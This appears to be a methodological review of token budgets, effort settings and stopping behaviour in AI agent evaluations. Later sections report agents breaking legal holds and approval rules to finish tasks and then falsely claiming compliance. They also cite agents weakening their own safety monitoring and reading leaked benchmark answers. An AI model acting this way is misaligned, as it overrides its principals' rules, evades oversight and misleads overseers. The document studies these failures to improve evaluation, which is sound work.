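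The generous rule, which counts any success, is appropriate when the user can tell whether an attempt worked. That is realistic for someone attacking a computer system, but not for a patient asking for medical advice.

### Testing whether the curve has levelled off

To judge whether a ceiling was high enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still rising at the end:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

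y(cap) is the success rate at the ceiling and y(cap/2) is the rate at half of it, both in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase. They called growth weak if g was below 1.

On a benchmark with a ceiling of 10 million tokens, a model might have solved 60.0% of its runs by 5 million. If it reaches 61.5% by 10 million, g = 1.5 / 0.301 ≈ 5.0 and the curve is still rising. If it reaches only 60.2%, g ≈ 0.7 and the curve has levelled off.

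By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in the larger cybersecurity test were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, but most of the later ones were still improving.

A threshold of 1 is strict for samples of this size. A benchmark with 100 tasks gives 500 runs per model in each condition, so two late successes add 0.4 points and raise g to 1.3. FrontierMath has only 60 runs per model in each condition, so one late success gives g ≈ 5.5. An evaluator with a small benchmark should check how many runs succeeded late before concluding that more tokens would help.

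The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If every agent stops by itself before 5 million tokens, then y(cap) equals y(cap/2) and g is zero, even if the model could have done more with the remaining tokens. To distinguish this from a real plateau, the evaluator needs to know how many unsolved runs were still active during the second half of the budget.

### How the ceiling changes estimates of progress

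AISI also measured how the token ceiling affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 80% probability. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the ceiling from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

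This happens because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed ceiling cuts them off first. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task, with a lot of variation around the trend. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

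The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A regulator who looked only at the low-budget figures would see both lower ability and slower growth.

These tasks suit large budgets because an agent can try an exploit and see whether it works. Still, they show how much a token limit can understate the abilities of agents that do keep working.

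### Experiments with a visible budget

Showing an agent its token budget is meant to keep it from stopping early or using tokens carelessly. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works.

The Google study found that its Budget Tracker improved accuracy. The tracker gives the agent a short guide to searching with a high or low allowance. After every tool call, it adds the number of searches and page visits used and remaining, with an instruction to make the best use of them. With an allowance of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. With an allowance of 10, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as the model achieved with an allowance of 100 and no tracker.

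Liu and colleagues then built a more elaborate harness called BATS, which plans around the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer, and decides whether to continue or start again. It keeps making new attempts until an allowance runs out, and another model picks the best answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp was 24.6% with BATS, compared with 12.6% with the plain agent. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check reached 18.7%. Making the agent use the rest of its allowance therefore added about 6 points, compared with 2 from the tracker alone.

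*Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, by Ramp, which sells software for controlling business spending, reports no benefit from showing agents a token budget. Ramp gave coding agents 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task and put a live counter in the prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget. Success, spending and the number of turns barely changed. Grading the agents on efficiency made no difference either. In over 5,000 turns, agents never used a tool for requesting more tokens.

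Ramp then made GPT-5.4 choose between extending its budget and ending the run when it reached the limit. It extended 97% of the time when the prompt presented extending as the default and 79% when the wording was neutral. Giving the decision to a separate model didn't work much better. On 100 tasks, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens, six models that saw only a snapshot of the work made the right choice 49–67% of the time. When Ramp told them the actual chance of success, they always chose correctly, so their errors came from misjudging the work.

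Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, compared telling an agent its budget with giving it an unrelated sentence of similar length, a control that the other studies lack. They had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair 136 short programs. A ceiling of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, cut the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the agent about the ceiling raised it to 57.9%, while the unrelated sentence, which described the task as part of a batch of evaluations, raised it to 60.7%. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the unrelated one (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A counter updated at every turn did no better than a neutral message at every turn.

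### Why the results differ

The agents were in different situations. Google's agents used about 14 of their 100 available searches, and a counter showing 86 left gives such an agent a reason to continue. Ramp's counter was meant to make agents more frugal, so we can learn little from its failure about whether a counter would help an agent that gives up. Nabi and colleagues' agents had enough budget for only about two attempts, so they had almost nothing to plan. Spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google's tracker also helped when agents were allowed only 10 searches.

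The unit of the budget probably matters, because an agent can count its searches but can't easily count its tokens or predict how many the next step will need. Nabi and colleagues suggest that telling an agent its limit might work better when the limit is on rounds rather than tokens, though they didn't test this. That would fit *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, in which agents told they had 8 actions tended to answer at the eighth. Greater general ability may not make an agent much better at tracking its budget, since *BAGEN* found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between the two.

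The Google tracker also included advice, and the study had no control with neutral text, so nobody has yet shown that the numbers themselves, rather than the added text, made the agents search better. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, adding an irrelevant sentence raised scores by 7.2 points, more than any gain from the tracker. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that the tracker's numbers were useless.

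Displaying the figure can also encourage waste, as when Fulcrum's agents used up their remaining labels by rescoring old prompts.

### A budget feature in the Claude API

Some AI companies now offer built-in token budgets that the model can see. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature for several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model sees a countdown as it works. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it, and a hard limit requires a separate setting. Anthropic publishes no figures for the feature's effect on scores.

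A token budget can itself cause early stopping. Anthropic warns that a model given a budget clearly too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, may refuse the job, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. If an agent stops unexpectedly early after a budget is set, raising the budget is the first fix to try.

An evaluator can easily set a task budget that is too small, or far too large, because the countdown counts tokens in an unusual way. It counts each piece of text once, when the model writes or first reads it, whereas Inspect's default also counts rereading. A 100-step run that Inspect records as 10 million tokens might therefore reduce the countdown by only 200,000. If an evaluator copied a 10-million-token ceiling into the task budget, the agent would still see 98% of its allowance remaining when the harness cut it off.

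Two smaller mistakes make the countdown inaccurate. If the developer's program resends the full history and also subtracts past spending from the remaining budget, the agent sees a figure that is too low and wraps up early. If the program compacts the history and doesn't pass on the remaining budget, the countdown starts again from the full total.

### Effort settings

An effort setting changes how the model works but doesn't give it a number to track. How it affects a score depends on whether the token limit leaves room for the extra work.

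Carlon, Ginis and Algaba measured this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (August 2026), using multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. They let two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, reason at low or medium effort until they finished. Then they took a high-effort attempt at the same question, cut it off at the same length and had the model answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

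Most of the lower-effort model's advantage at an early cut-off came from questions that it had finished and the high-effort model had not. On questions that neither had finished, the differences were small and mixed. The high-effort model could be more accurate when the researchers let it finish, so the early advantage doesn't mean that lower effort produces better reasoning.

In the same study, telling Qwen3-14B its token limit and asking it to be concise shortened its reasoning by 12–17%, but the size of the stated limit made little difference. When that limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on the harder question set rose only from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens. Carlon and colleagues tested single questions without tools, so their figures don't carry over directly to agents. The underlying problem still applies to agents, because an evaluator who raises the effort setting but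 leaves a tight token ceiling in place may cut off more runs and lower the score.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of effort settings for agents. Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but some failed tasks they had solved at a lower setting. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task ran only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The three-task drop is therefore weak evidence that the highest setting hurts performance.

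The evidence on behaviour is stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Sun and colleagues compare effort to a multiplier on the amount of work, because agents spent more even when the task didn't need it. Much of the extra work was checking. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) likewise found that higher effort shifted reasoning towards retrieving information, interpreting it, verifying results and recovering from errors.

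That makes the effort setting a plausible remedy for an agent that stops without checking its work. But longer runs can also raise a score by letting the agent find a leaked answer. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the official fix was sometimes visible in the repository's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

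Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows the attempt failed. This method matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark. It suits a company with a reliable test of the finished work. In an evaluation, it gives the agent several attempts and uses the scorer to choose between them, so the result isn't comparable with a single attempt at high effort.

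### A procedure for choosing a budget

The order of the steps matters because fixing early stops makes runs longer, which changes the ceiling they need.

1. **Run a pilot with a deliberately high ceiling and no displayed figure.** A high ceiling costs less than it appears to, because runs that end early don't use it. Include the longest tasks, and leave out any that the model already solves every time. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tried five effort settings for Claude Opus 5 on two tasks and got identical scores, because the model already had full marks at the default setting.

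2. **Count the failures that hit the ceiling separately from those that stopped.** Suppose 100 pilot runs have a ceiling of 8 million tokens. The agents have solved 53 by 4 million and 56 by 8 million. Of the 44 failures, 14 hit the ceiling and 30 stopped by themselves. Then g = 3 / 0.301 ≈ 10, so the curve is still rising, but a higher ceiling can add at most 14 points. The other 30 failures need a different remedy, such as a clearer definition of done or a continuation message.

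3. **Treat the early stops and run the pilot again.** Some of the 30 may now succeed, and others will keep working until they hit the ceiling. A limit that looked generous in the first pilot may be too low in the second.

4. **Double the ceiling until the last doubling adds few new successes.** If money runs out first, report the score as a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. More tokens may not rescue the runs that hit the ceiling. When Sonthalia and colleagues removed theirs, the number of clearly weak runs fell only from 48 to 47 out of 60.

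5. **Check that no other limit comes into force first.** A cap on messages, clock time or the length of one reply can end a run with most of its tokens unspent. For the two highest effort settings, Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens per reply.

6. **Compare at least two effort settings under the chosen ceiling.** If the higher setting scores worse, look at how many of its runs the harness cut off before concluding that the extra effort did harm.

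7. **Display a budget only if it helps in a test against neutral text of the same length.** A limit on tool calls is easier for the agent to follow than a limit on tokens. For Claude's task budgets, Anthropic suggests measuring spending without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that all but the most expensive 1% of runs stay within. The figure must use the same counting rule as the countdown.

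The published result should include the token ceiling, how tokens were counted, the effort setting, the exact text of any budget shown to the agent, and the share of runs that hit the ceiling. A curve of score against tokens is better than a single number because a reader with a smaller budget can look up the score for that budget.

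## Recognising when persistence does harm

A higher effort setting, a continuation message or a missing submit tool keeps an agent working whether or not it should. Over-persistence means carrying on when no amount of work will succeed, or when the agent can only succeed by breaking a rule. In the first case it wastes money, and in the second it can do damage that outlasts the run. The same model can stop too early on one task and too late on another, so a remedy for early stops needs testing on tasks where stopping is right.

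### Runs that were going to fail

*BAGEN*, which found that agents underestimate their spending, also tested whether they detect that a run is failing. The researchers recorded full runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the model that produced it and asked after every turn how much more it would need to spend. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

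On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

A harness could act on these predictions by ending a run the first time the model predicts that the task is impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where runs usually ended before the model made such a prediction.

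A policy like this can produce two kinds of error. A false abort ends a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue lets a failing run go on. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, each using 100,000 tokens if not stopped, and 60 of them would succeed. The harness stops 3 of those 60 and 20 of the 40 failures, all at the halfway point. The 3 stopped successes are false aborts, and the 20 failures left running are false continues.

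| | No early stopping | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 57 |
| Tokens used | 10 million | 8.85 million |
| Tokens per success | about 167,000 | about 155,000 |

Here the policy reduces the tokens used per success, because it saves 11.5% of the tokens and loses only 5% of the successes. But the predictions also use tokens. If they use more than 650,000 in total, or 6,500 per run, the net saving falls below 5% and each success takes more tokens than before. *BAGEN*'s savings don't account for the tokens used by the predictions.

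The actual predictions missed many failures. Claude Opus 4.7 would have stopped 62 of its 169 failed runs and let the other 107 continue. GPT-5.2 Instant would have stopped 124 of 215, but it also raised false alarms on 6.6% of the checks on successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Opus. These rates are per check, so the risk of a false alarm is higher over a long run with many checks. With ten independent checks at 2.2% each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or about 20%. The measured loss of success was much smaller, probably because many runs were short and the false alarms clustered in a few of them.

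False aborts do more harm in a capability evaluation than the table shows. In the example, the score drops from 60% to 57% because the harness itself stopped three runs early, although the model's ability hasn't changed. In *BAGEN*, "impossible" means impossible within the budget, so a correct alarm may only show that the budget was too small.

### A cheaper alarm

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure early enough, and with little enough computation, to save more than the predictions used. They trained small language models on finished coding runs, labelling each earlier stretch of a run by whether the run eventually passed its tests. The resulting monitor reads an agent's last three actions and their results at step 5 and at every third step after that, and ends the run if its estimate of failure crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so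 that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor rarely stopped runs. It stopped about 6 of the 119 failing runs and 3 of the 306 successful ones, and the cost per remaining success fell by 4.5%.

On a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the monitor cut the cost per remaining success by 24.2%, but it kept only 72.2% of the 144 successful runs, losing about 40. The share of tasks solved would have dropped from 68% to 49%. A company that can easily retry failed tasks might accept that, but it would ruin a measurement of what the model can do. The threshold was meant to lose 5% of successes but lost 28%, so anyone using such a monitor needs to recalibrate it on the tasks at hand.

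Large models made poor monitors because they cost too much. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor the SWE-bench Verified runs cost $33.20, compared with $0.44 for the small monitor, and more than doubled the cost per remaining success. Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor at telling failing runs from successful ones, but it still raised the cost per success by about a third on the runs it monitored.

### Recognising a useless source and searching anyway

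An agent can also see that its work is getting nowhere and carry on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* examined what agents thought of their search results separately from what they did next. The researchers gave seven agents questions that each required two facts, allowed up to eight actions per question, and controlled when the search tool failed. A failed search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In some conditions the tool recovered after one to three failures, which rewarded persistence, and in another it never recovered.

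When the researchers asked about each result, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer from memory at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

These agents had judged the evidence correctly, unlike the over-optimistic models in *BAGEN*. Their stated beliefs about whether further searching would be worthwhile varied between models and didn't explain their behaviour either. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B reported that answering immediately was the better choice, but it answered at only 32 of them.

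The experiment also shows the same model making both errors, persisting too long and stopping too early. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-8B got five useless results in a row on 292 questions and stopped to answer only one of them. When allowed to answer from its own knowledge, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Qwen3-32B changed similarly with its reasoning mode on. When the source never recovered, the share of questions it answered from memory rose from 11% to 97%. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, it quit before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

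Putting a stopping rule in the prompt helped only a little. When told to stop searching after five useless results in a row, only two of four open models followed the rule, both partially. Enforcing the rule in the harness worked for every model. The harness counted useless results and, after five in a row, removed every action except answering. Averaged over the six conditions, this raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly stopped in response to the evidence without help, success on the permanently failing source rose from 40% to 51%.

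A limit of five suits that experiment because any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. When the researchers made a source recover after five, the rule cut success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B, because it ended the search just before the source began to work. Anyone who adopts such a rule should base the limit on the recovery times of their own tools. When an answer needs a source, the agent's last permitted action should be to report that the source failed, since an answer from memory may be out of date.

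### Breaking a rule to finish

A persistent agent can also treat a prohibition as an obstacle to work around. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives such models more opportunities for unwanted actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that two incidents in which agents weakened its safety monitoring could be examples of "benign" over-persistence, though it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

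Incidents can't show how much of the behaviour comes from persistence, because nobody ran the same task without it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) at NAVER AI Lab, part of a South Korean internet company, made that comparison in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They wrote three tasks that an agent could not finish within the rules. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to delete still left the store too large, and the rest of the records were under a legal hold. The other two involved a software release that lacked approval and a customer list that included people whose details the company could not share. In each task the agent could always stop, leave the protected item alone and report the problem.

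To make the agents more persistent, the researchers told them to see the task through and sent up to six messages telling them to go back to work. Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% (56 of 192) to 58.3% (112 of 192). The software around the agents already urged them to complete their work, so they were under some pressure to finish even without these additions.

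They also tested four kinds of user, all with persistence switched on. The user sent a message whenever the agent marked a step complete or tried to stop. The silent user's message recorded only that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, the delegating user expressed trust, and the questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

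| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Persistence, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Persistence, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Persistence, assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Persistence, delegating user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Persistence, questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Among the open models, the questioning user brought violations back to roughly the rate without added persistence. Lee and colleagues conclude that only this kind of user does so. The contrast with a delegating user is strong, but the difference from a silent user could easily be chance, with 60 violations in 144 runs for the questioning user and 68 for the silent one. Part of the drop may also come from a pause for approval before the agent's first change, which was present with all four users but absent from the runs without a user. The clearer warning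 for the open models is that when the user expressed trust, violations were about as high as with no user.

Few people will question an agent after every step, so the researchers instead tried telling agents to keep a running file of what they were doing and the basis for each decision. On three of the models, violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% when a user questioned the agent. gpt-oss-20b wrote the file in every run but broke the rules just as often as without the instruction.

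On ten hard optimisation problems where no rule blocked the agent, the same persistence prompts raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. Solution quality on these problems stopped improving after the fourth message sending the agent back to work, so the fifth and sixth only made runs longer.

### Where the rule is written

Three tasks are too few to show how common the problem is, or what an evaluator could change besides persistence. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary assignment, such as paying a grant or cleaning up storage, that it can complete in full only by overriding someone else's authority. Nobody is available to give approval, so the correct response is to do the permitted part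 and report the rest.

Every scenario has three versions. In one, the rule appears in an internal document that the task points to, and the agent's work tools show which items it covers. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. The last has no rule and permits the action, which lets the researchers detect agents that are too cautious to do legitimate work. Twelve open models made 13,968 runs. The violation rates, averaged over the models, were:

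| | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence raised violations whether the rule was in a document or in the instruction, but the rule's location mattered more. The violation rate was 32.2% without persistence when the rule was in a document, and 8.5% with persistence when the rule was in the instruction. An organisation that needs persistent agents can therefore avoid most of these violations by repeating the relevant rule in the task instruction.

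In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. They seem to give an instruction from the user more weight than a rule they find while working, even when the user has no authority to waive the rule.

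The models varied widely around the averages. Before the researchers added any persistence, six models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%. With persistence, the rate was 1.0% for GLM 5.3 and 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Even a fairly careful model could get much worse, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did when its rate rose from 5.7% to 14.4%.

Limiting the number of continuation messages would not solve the problem. In half of the 439 cases where a model broke a rule only with persistence, it did so before the harness had sent any such message, when the agent had seen only the opening instructions to finish. When agents instead received a notice each time they stopped, with no request to continue, violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons. The demand to finish therefore seems to matter more than the interruption.

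The median number of tool calls per run also rose from 22 to 41, and the median input rose from 255,000 tokens to 934,000.

The agents' final reports were unreliable. Among 178 violations that a language model reviewed, the agent falsely reported following the rule in 60 and admitted the violation in only 67, often with an excuse. The six models that broke the most rules were also the least likely to admit it.

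These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every scenario with a rule forced a choice between the rule and the goal. The study also covered only open models in one harness. It added persistence through prompts, and a model trained to be persistent might behave differently.

### Making an honest failure acceptable

An instruction that demands completion should also describe an acceptable way to fail. For the store of records, it might read:

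> Bring the archive under 500 GB. Do not delete any record under a legal hold. If you cannot get under 500 GB without breaking that rule, delete what you are allowed to delete, then report the size you reached and what kept you from reaching the target. That report counts as finishing the job.

The harness also has to let the agent stop when a rule prevents completion. In both NAVER studies, the harness told the agent to continue whenever it stopped short of the goal, so an agent that had correctly reported a legal hold received up to six more demands to finish. A stop hook that checks only the size of the archive would do the same. It also needs to end the run as "blocked" when the agent names a rule that prevents completion and a check confirms that the rule exists and applies.

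Without that check, the exit could encourage agents to give up on tasks they could finish. Qwen3-8B's response to being allowed to answer from memory shows how strongly a loose permission can affect an agent's behaviour. Tying the permission to a condition, such as having first deleted everything the rules allow, limits the agent's opportunity to quit early. Neither NAVER study tested such wording, so an evaluator should try it on both solvable and impossible tasks.

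The limit on what an agent may do belongs next to the instruction to finish, for the reason *Unfinished-Bench* demonstrates. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, until it trained them to do better. On long runs, a continuation message that repeats "finish the task" may therefore also need to repeat a limit such as "do not touch records under a legal hold".

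### Putting impossible tasks in the test set

A test set in which every task has a solution can't detect over-persistence, because continuing is always the right choice. Worse, a scorer that checks only whether the agent reached the goal can count a rule violation as a success. This would have happened with some of the harmful runs in the NAVER tasks, where reaching the literal goal always required breaking a rule.

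The evaluator can add impossible tasks by taking solvable ones and changing a single fact, for example by placing a legal hold on records that the agent could otherwise delete. The agent shouldn't be able to recognise the impossible versions by their style. Scoring both versions gives two rates:

early-stop rate = solvable tasks the agent abandoned / solvable tasks

violation rate = impossible tasks on which the agent broke a rule / impossible tasks

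Reporting them together prevents a misleading result in either direction. An agent that gives up on every task has a violation rate of zero. In *Unfinished-Bench*, gpt-oss-20b often used none of its work tools, so some of its apparent good behaviour was failure to do the task. The evaluator should also record how much of its budget each agent uses on the impossible tasks, since an agent can follow every rule and still use the whole budget on a goal it can't reach.

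Violations need measuring again whenever someone strengthens a persistence prompt, adds a continuation loop or moves to a more persistent model, because a result that is accurate for one setting can be a bad prediction for another. GPT-5.6 Luna broke no rules in 48 runs without added persistence. With no violations in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is 6%. With added persistence, the measured rate was 27.1%.

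Suppose a persistence prompt produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Default prompt | Persistence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks abandoned | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Impossible tasks with a broken rule | 2 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

In a sealed sandbox with no real records, the persistence prompt gives a better estimate of what the model can do, and the evaluator can use it while reporting the nine violations. A company planning to run the agent on its own archive should not accept the prompt as it stands. It could state the legal hold in the instruction, let the agent end a task by reporting that it is "blocked", and run both sets again to see whether the violations fall without the early stops returning.

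## Deciding whether the agent could not do the task or stopped by default

An evaluator who has read the transcripts and tried some remedies still has to decide whether the agent stopped early by default or because it did not know how to continue. Published studies contain evidence for both explanations, but some of it is weaker than it looks.

### METR's three classes of failure

In its 2024 guidelines, METR sorts failures into three classes by how hard they would be to fix:

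- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly every kind of task, such as a little training, a change to the harness or a bug fix.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or forget its goal.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the same fix could do harm on other tasks.

METR puts different kinds of early stop in different classes. It counts giving up with plenty of token budget left as spurious, along with waiting for approval and describing the work instead of doing it. It counts abandoning a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff, and next lists the opposite fault, pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long. Misjudging how many tokens an approach will need is a real failure if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates.

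One stop can fit two of these descriptions. An agent might try a software library, get an error and submit a partial answer with most of its tokens unused. Giving up on the library, which METR calls a tradeoff, led the agent to give up on the task, which METR calls spurious. Telling every agent to keep trying might help this one finish the task but make another use its whole budget on a library that doesn't work.

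METR suggests that a habit may be spurious if it appears repeatedly, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct it. An agent that keeps asking "Shall I continue?" easily fits this description. Abandoning a line of proof is harder to classify, because only a mathematician could tell whether the proof was promising.

Under the guidelines, evaluators look for fixes on a set of development tasks, then score the agent on separate test tasks. Real failures on the test tasks still count as failures. For a spurious failure, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success. Counting early stops as successes is a bad option because nobody saw the rest of the run. If an agent solved 34 of 100 tasks and gave up on 58 others, it would score 92% under this rule.

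METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three classes are natural groupings. When it tested OpenAI's first o1 models later in 2024, it could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities, partly because so many failures still looked fixable after it had improved the harness. METR's November update on models' ability to do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR's February 2026 comparison of harnesses doesn't test the three classes, so they are better treated as a checklist than as a diagnosis.

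An evaluator can get closer to a diagnosis by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does a remedy that contains no task knowledge recover the score?
2. Does the score rise when the agent does more work?
3. Does another harness change the result?
4. Does the gain hold on unseen tasks?

The first question comes first because it is cheap to answer and can settle many cases. The last needs a finished remedy to test.

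### Remedies that contain no task knowledge

Task knowledge is anything that helps the agent solve the problem. "The fault is in the date parser" is task knowledge, but "nobody can answer questions during this run" is only a fact about the agent's situation. If telling the agent a fact like that is enough for it to finish, the agent already had the ability it needed. Some remedies fall between the two. Telling an agent that a solution exists, or that 70 pages remain, doesn't show it how to do the work, but a real user might not know either fact. The evaluator should test such statements separately. For example, Fulcrum's best results combined fresh starts with prompts that told the agent roughly what score was possible.

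It is also useful to try the opposite and give the agent the method.

| What it takes to recover the score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A neutral message, or a fact about the agent's situation | The agent stopped by default |
| A higher limit alone | The limit was too low |
| Information about how to solve the task | The agent couldn't find the method, or didn't look for long enough |
| Nothing tried so far, including the full method | The agent probably can't carry out the method |

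*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, seems to belong in the last row. It tested whether agents could match SDPO, a recent improvement in training language models. Human researchers developed SDPO, which has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent something comparable. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

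GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised the paper, and in a separate experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the text. None of the three matched the paper's result. Since these agents didn't have to come up with the idea, their failure is better evidence of inability than Epoch's first result.

However, the GPU time overstates how hard the first two agents looked for a new method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The study also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye don't report trying a fresh start or any other remedy for giving up.

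### Whether more work raises the score

A remedy can fail because the agent ignored it. Before concluding that extra effort is useless, the evaluator should check that the agent made an extra effort, by counting tool calls and, where possible, the number of different things it tried. If an agent responds to a continuation message by submitting again without doing more work, its unchanged score doesn't show what more work would have achieved.

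SkillHorizon's figures on longer budgets illustrate the problem. Liu and colleagues took 3,374 runs in which the agent had failed a business check by the time it had made as many tool calls as the scripted reference solution. They compared each run's state at that point with its state at the full allowance of up to 1.5 times as many calls.

| Size of task | Completion at reference calls | Completion at full allowance | Success at reference calls | Success at full allowance |
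|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 61.0% | 88.6% | 13.6% | 70.8% |
| 1M | 51.2% | 56.9% | 5.3% | 27.4% |

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a longer budget by reading the same recorded runs at two points, so an agent that had stopped by the first point has the same completion at both. On the largest tasks, where many agents had stopped by then, the longer budget added only 5.7 percentage points of completion, compared with 27.6 on the smallest. The small average gain is partly a result of early stopping, so it doesn't show that agents can't make good use of extra work on large tasks. Task success still rose by 22 points, which means that a good number of the agents that were still working went on to finish.

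The study's data on repeated attempts have the same ambiguity. When an agent failed a check on one of its goals in the largest tasks, it passed within seven further checks 73.0% of the time. In 2.3% of cases, it failed all seven. In the remaining 24.7%, it never passed and got fewer than seven further checks because it moved on, stopped or ran out of calls. Agents therefore left far more goals than they repeatedly failed. But they may have left the hardest ones, so we can't assume that they would have met most of them by persisting.

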